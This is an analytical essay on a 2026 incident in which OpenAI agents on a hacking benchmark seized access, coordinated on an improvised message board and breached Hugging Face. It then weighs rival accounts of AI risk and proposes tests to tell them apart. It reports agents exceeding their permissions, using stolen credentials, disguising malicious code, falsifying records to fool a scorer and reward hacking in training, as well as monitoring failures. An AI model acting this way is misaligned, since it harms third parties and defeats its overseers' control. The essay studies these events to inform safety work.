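OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a sandbox. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

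Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

The discussion began on 8 July, when an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help on an internal server that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. Other agents found the request and replied. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

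Within hours the agents had a way to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have scored full marks on the first night. Instead they spent days trying to fool the check they expected. One agent coordinated much of this work and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

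On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part. Most agents that found the board had already got stuck and started looking for a way to cheat, so the figure is a poor guide to how the tens of thousands of other agents would have behaved.

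The attack faltered early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Nobody knows how far the attack would have got if those agents had kept running.

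### What the agents were given and what they took

People had granted the agents very little, so almost all of their reach during the attack was seized.

| Where | Access granted | Access seized | When | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research systems | A sandbox, and software packages from an internal server | Internet access, and eventually administrator control of a research cluster | 8 to 20 July, after an earlier episode in May to July | A server outage on 4 July; OpenAI later had to rebuild the cluster |
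| Hugging Face | None | The ability to run commands on 41 production workers (programs that process datasets), administrator-level access to groups of machines, four private code repositories | 10 to 13 July | Stolen credentials; private data copied, some of it into public datasets |
| Other outside services | None | A customer's sandbox at the cloud company Modal; a user's account on a storage platform that OpenAI doesn't name | 9 to 13 July | Use as staging posts; OpenAI found no damage to the platforms themselves |

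OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. It also corrected its description of the incident as it learned more. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says the company later acknowledged limited use of four accounts on outside services and said GPT-6 Astra was not involved. The technical report adds that a different unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, regained administrator access to the package server on 19 July using material earlier agents had left behind.

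A few agents requested permission to view private datasets, and some received it. One agent chose which stolen account to ask from, picking one that looked well established and therefore more likely to win approval. The dataset's owner would have seen what looked like a request from an ordinary user, and every record would have shown any resulting access as permitted.

Several safeguards were missing. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the production system prompt, standing instructions that encourage a model to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed risky commands before they ran. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations.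 It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI has used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring.

People had also seen warnings. In late May an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were passing messages through the package server. The staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server, and the security team found that agents had gained administrator rights. The team took the server offline, closed the routes it knew about and let the evaluations resume on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

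The idea that organisations extend trust in stages assumes that people who notice misbehaviour will stop the system or repair it. OpenAI's staff noticed misbehaviour three times, made one serious repair, and restarted the tests within two days. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to the July incident did not know about the message board or how much the agents' messages mattered, although another team had seen activity on the board in May.

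The agents' quick return after the repair looks like a clear example of the nearest unblocked strategy, but it may also have a less dramatic explanation that is only slightly more reassuring. OpenAI had trained the research model during weeks when it could reach both the message board and the internet. The July agents may have looked for both because the model had learned in training that they were available.

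### Why the agents joined in

OpenAI and METR give slightly different accounts of the motive. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. METR examined 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30.

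METR had an AI system do this sorting and did not have time to check it carefully. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied throughout on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. For example, when one agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless test, the model's summary didn't make the deception clear. METR didn't catch the model lying, but says it might have missed this. The AI Futures Project had argued that control without alignment would not be enough, partly because defenders might be unable to trust their own tools. METR's outside investigators had to depend on such a tool to find out what had happened.

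The agents understood that the attack was outside their task. METR found no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was allowed. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

A few agents held back. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Another had found a way into an email account and asked the other agents whether it could write to a dataset's owner. One of them vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the agent that had asked complied. Such reservations slightly changed how some agents took part, but rarely led them to refuse.

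Narayanan and Kapoor's critics can find considerable support in these incidents. The agents had no permitted way to reach their goal, and they turned to resources useful for almost any task. About two thirds of the 100 agents METR examined showed a broad interest in credentials or shared computing. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the message board, which fits Yudkowsky's view that the danger comes from the work and grows with the effort spent on it.

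But survival is also on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, and the agents gave it up rather easily. Dozens of their experiments required an agent to risk crashing its own machine or ending its own run so that others could learn from the result. One agent with a large unused budget hesitated, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is consequentialist reasoning of a sort, since an agent that had already spoiled its chance of passing had little left to lose. But nothing in its assignment gave it a reason to care about other agents' scores. OpenAI believes that the cooperation spread from training in which models were meant to work together. That is closer to a trained habit than to a conclusion drawn from a goal, and it fits "shaped cognition" better than the picture of a single-minded planner.

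The agents also took on goals from one another. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test target. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation. When a model takes its goals from its prompt, its good behaviour depends on whoever writes the prompt, and in this case other agents were writing it.

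This makes giving agents short tasks a weaker precaution than it looks. The agent that set up the board was running low on budget when a new agent arrived with the same task. The first agent passed on its notes, and the new one turned them into a research programme for hundreds of others. The project continued after the first agent's run ended, although no agent needed a goal that extended beyond its own run.

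### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

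The missing safeguard was more basic than at OpenAI, since a configuration error had connected a supposedly sealed simulation to the internet. Nobody had knowingly given the models internet access, but the models had not really seized it either. They did seize access to the three organisations, although a model that took its instructions at face value could have believed that the organisations were part of the exercise. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence of overreach than the one at Hugging Face, where the agents recognised that they were attacking a third party, but at least as strong evidence of carelessness. The earliest test took place about three months before the public learned of the problem.

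AISI's case is useful because the total number of runs is known. Business Standard's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (2026) reports that the institute examined 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. About 8% of runs contained at least one such action, and those runs averaged nearly two. This suggests that such behaviour is neither universal nor extremely rare, but the rate does not measure how serious the actions were, and a cybersecurity test invites more of them than ordinary work would.

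METR notes that improvised message boards have also turned up in incidents involving other companies' agents. In their September essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mention OpenAI agents that communicated through an old wiki site despite a ban, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious programs to it. Several laboratories now train agents to be persistent and to work together, so a shared cause seems more likely than a flaw in one laboratory's methods, but nobody has published a comparison that would confirm this.

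### Alignment failure or neglected security?

Many AI safety researchers see the incidents as an alignment crisis. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, these researchers expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly, making incidents more common and more damaging. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, expressed a similar view in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

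OpenAI's own investigation provides the best evidence for this reading. The company reviewed records of the research model's training and found that complex cheating had become more frequent as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate software it was not allowed to see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent took full control of its machine to change the date on a social media post. Training rewarded these shortcuts and so made them more likely. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also became much more frequent.

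None of this is quite evidence that overreach grows with capability. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate. The behaviour grew with the rewards for it. The research model made up 95% of the attackers, but determining whether it joined the attack at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol would require knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

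People who work in computer security have mostly drawn a different lesson. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, points to significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. Narayanan and Kapoor add that most practitioners don't regard the incidents as a new milestone in what AI can do. On this view, OpenAI ran software it knew was good at hacking, connected it to a server that could reach the internet, and didn't watch it closely enough.

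OpenAI replies that the agents relied on previously unknown vulnerabilities, which routine patching could not have fixed. This is partly fair, but defence in depth is meant for that situation, and at least one of the flaws that agents later used inside OpenAI was already public. Neglect is a weaker explanation for what happened at Hugging Face. The company had not launched any agents, and its production system was built to withstand attack, yet agents went from one compromised program to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours.

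After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym if it had the same instructions and surrounding software as ChatGPT. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. If capability alone produced overreach, changing the instructions and software should have made much less difference. The result supports the view that deployment practice matters a great deal, but it is preliminary and comes from the company whose practice was at fault.

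Safeguards that make attacks rarer still leave a problem of scale. Suppose 10% of agents would attack infrastructure without the safeguards and 0.1% would with them. With the safeguards in place, a company that runs 30 agents will probably see no attacks, but one that runs 30,000 should still expect about 30. A low rate per agent is also much less reassuring when agents can share what they find. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents used working credentials that one agent had found.

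OpenAI concluded, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour behind it had emerged more than two months earlier. The company has some interest in this conclusion, because a hard scientific problem is less embarrassing than unheeded alerts alone. But the evidence supports it, since the agents were disposed to attack and the barriers were too weak. Fixing either problem might have protected Hugging Face in July.

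### What Narayanan and Kapoor revised

In their September essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with both camps. They fault OpenAI for not using known controls and argue that existing norms of organisational governance would also have prevented the incident. They accept the safety researchers' call for urgent technical and political action, but not the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself.

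Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they neglected the risks of development and evaluation, trusted companies too much and underplayed how unevenly AI's abilities develop. These concessions are significant because the original argument relied on people having many chances to intervene before a new capability affected anyone. In July there were hardly any such chances. The research model had no customers, no product and no planned release, yet its agents gained administrator-level access to another company's machines. Slow adoption offered no protection because nobody had to adopt the model for this to happen. The deployment control account can accommodate this if "deployment" includes running a model in a test, but it then has to rely on the internal discipline of a few laboratories, which Narayanan and Kapoor now say they trusted too much.

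Their remedy is consistent with that. Besides legal liability for AI companies, they want organisational governance standards to become a main way of "pacing the frontier", a phrase they take from Amodei. They argue that control should become a recognised job and part of every other job, as cybersecurity has.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the incidents support their continuity hypothesis depends on the agents having done little harm and hidden their traces badly. The harm was indeed limited, but partly because the agents did not want to do more, rather than because of anyone's controls. One agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but decided not to do either because of what it called huge ethical risks. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent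 "wasn't trying to break things".

The claim about hiding is harder to assess. In at least 96 of the transcripts that METR reviewed, agents had falsified records of their actions, and many more were interested in doing so. Nearly all of this was meant to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found very little reasoning about how to avoid being noticed by people. The agents left plenty of traces, but this isn't good evidence of how well they could hide from people, because they hardly tried.

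### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Oxford student Nobel Suhendra argue in the Noema essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself. It assumes a system intelligent enough to overcome any real-world obstacle but unable to notice when circumstances have made its instructions absurd. A truly general intelligence, they say, would step back and ask what the instructions were for. People do this when their plans keep failing, and this capacity also makes them responsible for their actions.

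On their account, language models can't step outside a purpose they have been given. The account calls them "plot extenders" because they continue a story that their instructions began and treat every surprise as a problem to solve within it. On this view, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were stuck inside a purpose that someone had given them rather than escaping human purposes, and the incident shows a limit of the agents' intelligence.

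Much of this fits what happened in July. The agents had the answer within hours but spent days attacking a company to satisfy a check that did not exist. None of them told a person that the tasks were broken, which a sensible employee would have done first.

The transcripts don't entirely fit this view, however. Some agents questioned what they were doing, called it unethical and left, while others questioned it and carried on. Archer and Suhendra could answer that these agents were only continuing a different plot, one about a scrupulous hacker. But then no behaviour could count against their view, so it would no longer be a claim about what happened.

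Safety researchers have a more direct reply, which they developed long before the essay. Yudkowsky and Soares define "wanting" by behaviour, so a system can want something in their sense without owning its goals or reflecting on them. Bostrom's paperclip maker was dangerous because it pursued its goal without evaluating it. If Archer and Suhendra are right that models can pursue a plan with great skill but can't step back to evaluate it, they have described the danger these writers fear under another name. Their argument does count against the idea of an AI system with a secret agenda of its own, and nothing METR or OpenAI found in July supports that idea.

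### How the laboratories responded

OpenAI's immediate response was drastic by industry standards. It stopped the evaluations on 20 July and ended all work with the research model on 25 July, then moved copies of the model into restricted storage. It paused reinforcement learning on the models it intended to release next and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI has also begun to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping.

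The rule about alerts addresses the failure of 27 June, when staff traced an alert correctly but let the run continue, while the change to rewards addresses the behaviour itself. The measures therefore reflect both readings of the incident, and they required some sacrifice from the company. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, two days after publishing its findings, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

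Less than a month later, OpenAI had to stop again. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended the run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Soon afterwards, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

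The September incident could mean that the new controls had failed, since an agent got out again, or that they were working, since OpenAI stopped the run and paused the rest without first hearing from a victim. In July, Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The comparison is encouraging, but it rests on two incidents and on OpenAI's description of both.

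Outsiders have had only limited means of checking that description. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, gave them more than a thousand transcripts that included the models' reasoning, and asked them back twice when they found gaps in the data. But OpenAI also set the terms, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the investigators looked only at the week from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate, or whether the planned repairs would work. METR stands by its findings but admits that its concern not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions.

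A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms far too restrictive. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies won't agree to it. METR's proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, is similar in substance. Outside researchers would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

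Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the response that best fits the deployment control account. The company found that the model did not stay within its bounds and declined to release it to millions of customers, at some cost to itself. But withholding a product does not contain a model during the training and testing needed to find out whether it is safe to sell, and both the Hugging Face attack and the September escape happened at that stage, before any release.

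## Observations that would tell the two accounts apart

The incidents of 2026 were a poor test of the two accounts because both camps found support in them. A better test would be an observation that only one account predicts.

### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor have named several results that would count against their view. The clearest appears in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement with three members of the AI Futures Project who also wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply. The statement describes strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as the best people and can do almost everything people do, only faster and more cheaply. If anyone develops and deploys such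 systems within a decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. The view might survive if that took longer.

This condition is clear, but it would be met only once strong AGI exists, when a mistake about whether controls hold would do the most harm.

According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Narayanan also told Asterisk magazine that he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over, and people could argue at length about what counts as fairly general-purpose. Such an assistant would be better evidence about adoption than about seized access, since its users would choose what to connect it to.

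Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion is easier to check, and the results so far are close. But Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that they don't regard the limit on human performance as fixed. Better polling and better training improve forecasts, and some of that training may come from research done with AI. This is sensible, but it makes the prediction harder to refute, because any advance in AI can also help the people it is compared with. A fair test would have to specify in advance which tools those people may use.

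They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities improve quickly, so they don't count a weak model as evidence for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. They found it strange that interest in their essay rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and disappointed many users. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

In September 2026, AI as Normal Technology proposed testing whether companies change their behaviour after the incidents. This test measures how people respond. It can't show whether controls will hold against a stronger model, because companies could reform thoroughly and still lose control of such a model.

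In its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI would enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. The three AI 2027 authors who signed the joint statement gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Seven months earlier, their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031. But a delay doesn't refute their claim about what will happen once such systems exist.

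It is harder to say what would count against Yudkowsky and Soares's view, but their claim that curing ageing would take a goal-oriented system suggests one possible observation. If an AI system cured ageing after months of largely independent research, and investigators confirmed that it had left useful passwords and idle computers alone throughout, the result would be very hard to reconcile with their view. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer this as a test, and, like strong AGI, it would come late.

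### A failed search for disagreement

The joint statement began with a workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Over two days, participants from both camps looked for a near-term question on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then wrote a first draft of the views they shared.

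Kapoor and colleagues agree that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems might match or beat human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also agree that at the end of 2029 an AI system might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably, and might falsely report that it had done so. Neither outcome would therefore distinguish their views. They disagree about how much the benchmark scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks measure real work poorly, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

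The five writers on the two sides agree on more of the safety question than their public dispute suggests. They all think that alignment is unsolved and that, on the current trajectory, models will continue to be misaligned in ways that evaluations often miss. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not to give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They disagree about stronger systems. The AI 2027 side expects controls other than alignment to fail "as AIs become increasingly superhuman", and Narayanan and Kapoor do not.

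The two sides therefore disagree about a trend. Neither testing one model at one time nor forecasting AI capabilities well can settle the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor praise a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, for its eerily accurate predictions about the technology of the following years. They say that he mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong, which he later conceded.

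### Varying capability and controls separately

Capability and controls usually change together, because a company that releases a better model also updates its safeguards. An experiment can separate them by comparing a weaker and a stronger model under the same controls, then comparing weak and strong controls on the same model.

Suppose a laboratory gives an older and a newer model the same 1,000 maintenance tasks. Each model does every task twice, once under weak controls and once under every control the laboratory knows how to apply, including least privilege, monitoring and an automatic stop. The laboratory counts the tasks in which a model gains access that nobody gave it. The numbers below are invented.

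| | Older model | Newer model, if the deployment control account is right | Newer model, if convergent consequentialism is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures under weak controls | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Seizures under full controls | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Share that full controls prevent | 95% | 95% | 50% |

The last row shows the proportion of seizures under weak controls that full controls prevent, calculated as one minus the ratio of seizures under full controls to seizures under weak controls. This proportion should stay high as models improve if the deployment control account is right, but fall if convergent consequentialism is right, because models that search better find more of the routes that the controls leave open.

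Both accounts allow the rise from 20 to 60 in the top row, so a study that only tested newer models under weak controls would do little to distinguish them. The middle row is more useful because the accounts differ there. A difference between 3 and 30 seizures in 1,000 tasks is far too large to be chance, so the experiment wouldn't need to be enormous. But even if the deployment control account is right, seizures triple from 1 to 3, because controls that work as well as before still let more through when there are more attempts.

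Researchers would have to count failed attempts to overreach as well as successful ones to tell whether a model had become more willing to try or only better at it. The models they compare would also need similar training, because a laboratory that rewards persistence in its newer model changes that model's habits as well as its skill. They could compare earlier and later versions from one training run, though these also differ in habits, or test the same model with more time to reason.

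OpenAI and AISI have already run parts of this experiment. OpenAI varied the safeguards around a model after the Hugging Face break-in, and AISI compared successive OpenAI models in one simulation. Neither result shows whether the benefit of good controls shrinks from one generation of models to the next.

Narayanan and Kapoor now say that control will keep pace only if people invest in it, so they could accept that last year's controls fail against this year's model. A fair experiment therefore needs another condition, in which defenders may update the controls and researchers record how much of the computing budget the controls use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that holding the older model to one seizure takes 2% of the budget. If 3% is enough to hold the newer model to three, control is keeping pace. If it takes 40%, or if no amount is enough, the AI Futures Project's prediction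 is coming true. The share of the budget needed to hold seizures down is probably the best single measure of who is right.

### Seven observations and what each account predicts

A full experiment of this kind would be expensive, and outsiders couldn't run it without a laboratory's help. The table lists it with six other observations, some of which need only good records.

| Observation | Deployment control account | Convergent consequentialism | How to measure it | What could mislead |
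|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of full controls as models improve | Stays high if people keep investing | Shrinks | The experiment above | Models that recognise a test; changes in training |
| Seized access that persists after discovery | Ends soon after people notice | Agents keep it or regain it by another route | Time from discovery to last use; reappearance after repairs | Incomplete repairs; habits from training |
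| Overreach on tasks that don't reward it | Rare, and no more common in better models | More common in better models | Easy tasks with unneeded passwords in view | Habits from other tasks that did reward it |
| Concealment from people | Clumsy at first, and detection keeps up | Improves with skill, especially after penalties | Compare agents' reports with records they can't alter | Nobody counts the cases that agents hide well |
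| Coherence of errors on long tasks | No firm prediction | Errors increasingly serve one aim | Repeat each task and separate consistent from scattered error | False beliefs also cause consistent errors |
| Lag between a capability and its authorised use | Years or decades in consequential work | No firm prediction, since seized access needs no authorisation | Date of first reliable performance to date of routine permission | Counting a product's release as its use |
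| Company conduct after a warning | Lasting changes, even costly ones | No firm prediction; changes won't be enough for much stronger systems | Check whether new rules survive when they delay a product | Companies describing their own conduct |

The third row is valuable because it covers rule-breaking that can't be explained as a way to finish the assignment, such as an agent copying passwords it doesn't need while installing routine updates. If this happened more often with each generation of models, the case for convergent consequentialism would become much stronger. If it stayed rare in systems that did excellent work on long, difficult projects, the case would become weaker.

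Persistence after discovery separates the accounts for a different reason. On the deployment control account, much of the safety comes from people's ability to respond, so a break-in alone is compatible with it. A break-in that people know about and can't end is harder to reconcile with it. The quick return of OpenAI's agents in July doesn't settle the matter, because the repairs were incomplete. For a clean test, the company would have to apply an agreed list of controls before concluding that repairs had failed.

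The lag between a capability and its authorised use is the best measure of the economic half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In July 2026, Narayanan still expected the lag to last decades, according to Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. Measuring it requires knowing when a capability arrived, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to that. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a system that warns when agents cross thresholds for real-world effects in particular fields. They wrote that crossing these thresholds would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more acutely. *At a glance*, an index of their essays, also lists a 2026 project to evaluate AI on "long, messy tasks" and a paper on measuring how reliable agents are.

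Even a long lag in deployment would not settle the safety question. For example, hospitals could take 20 years to let AI prescribe drugs, while AI agents in a laboratory could learn to defeat every control around them in two years. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for concluding that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually.

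Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that there is "no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts", the words their index uses to summarise a May 2025 essay. If seized access stayed near zero for several generations of models and then rose sharply under unchanged controls, that would count against the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares would be much less surprised, because an opening can exist for years before a system becomes skilled enough to use it.

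### How far an observation should move opinion

An observation is evidence for one account over another to the extent that it is more likely if that account is true. One can express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation on one account divided by its probability on the other. Then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose testers find that agents overreach more often under weak controls. That result is very likely under convergent consequentialism, say 0.9. It is also fairly likely, say 0.6, under the deployment control account, in which controls matter. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

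Suppose agents keep seized access for months even though a company has made full use of known controls. The probability of this might be 0.7 if convergent consequentialism is right about these systems and 0.1 if the deployment control account is right, so observing it would favor convergent consequentialism by a factor of 7.

| Initial probability of convergent consequentialism | After more overreach under weak controls | After lasting seized access despite full controls |
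|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% |
| 10% | 14% | 44% |

The percentages assume that one of the two accounts is true, but both could be wrong, for example if capable models turn out to be erratic in ways that neither predicts.

Weak evidence adds up quickly only when the observations are independent. Five independent observations with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 7.6, slightly more than that of one case of lasting seized access. But incidents in the same year at companies that train models in similar ways are hardly independent. If a shared training method caused all five, they should change opinion little more than one of them would.

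Finding nothing is also evidence. If a company used every known control, gave its agents real opportunities and found no access that they had seized and kept, the likelihood ratio would be 0.3/0.9, or one third. Someone who began at 50% should then drop to 25%. A sceptic about AI risk and a believer can disagree about all these numbers, and it is useful for them to do so before the test.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably dislike this exercise. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. The AI Futures Project replies that the same is true of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a more ordinary risk. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Estimating a likelihood ratio is less demanding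 than forecasting either event, since it only requires judging how likely a particular test result would be under each account. People can still disagree widely about that. If someone raised the 0.1 in the example to 0.4, the ratio would fall from 7 to 1.75.

### Why the evidence so far fits both accounts

Nobody has yet made the observation with the ratio of 7. OpenAI's agents seized a great deal of access in 2026, but several known controls were missing, so Narayanan and Kapoor can correctly say that the company failed to apply their remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares can also correctly say that the agents went around whatever restrictions they met.

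Early warning signs also fit both accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous behaviour to become visible while agents are still clumsy. People who expect capable AI to seek power also expect weaker systems to try it and fail. The accounts differ over what happens after the warnings, which depends on models and controls that don't exist yet.

Tests have a further weakness, which is that a model may detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model detects four tests out of five and never seizes access in those. In the example above, the chance of seeing lasting seized access in a single test then falls from 0.7 to 0.14 under convergent consequentialism, and from 0.1 to 0.02 under the deployment control account. If testers see it, the ratio of the two chances is still 7. If they don't, the ratio is 0.86/0.98, or about 0.88, and someone who began at 50% on convergent consequentialism should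 drop only to 47%. Test awareness of this kind therefore weakens reassuring results far more than alarming ones.

Years of manageable agents would surprise neither camp, mainly because the strong version of the pessimistic claim concerns much more capable systems. In the joint statement, both camps agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology before strong AGI, although the AI 2027 side thinks it might stop being one somewhat earlier. Only the direction of change during those years can help tell the two accounts apart, so the benefit of controls has to be measured across several generations of models.

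### Can either account be refuted?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that nothing could refute. They have a stake in the matter, since critics tell them that their own work will destroy the world. The three accept that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence, and ask instead for predictions about earlier systems. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its developers never trained it for, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

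Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a language model's friendliness is weak evidence of its goals, because its developers trained it until it behaved that way and many different goals could lead a model to play a friendly role. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. She might be planning to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take that possibility seriously without specific evidence.

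The cookie example is only half right. If the company had trained a colleague to bring cookies, and would have altered her until she did, her bringing them would be weaker evidence of her character, but still some evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test and regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and say that these look just like what their theory predicts. If such behaviour makes the theory more likely, then all the conversations without it must make the theory less likely, at least slightly.

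Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer the list as evidence of "alien drives", even though blackmail, cheating and flattery are all familiar human behaviour. This is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but it matters less for the question of power, because people seek power too. An agent that took over 90 machines would control them whether or not its motive was humanlike.

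Yudkowsky and Soares's other answer is to divide the future into a period before AI is strong enough to kill everyone and a period after. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the second, so success with today's models would not guarantee success later. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They point to Microsoft, which would be hard to switch off but couldn't take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, where people can observe and correct problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

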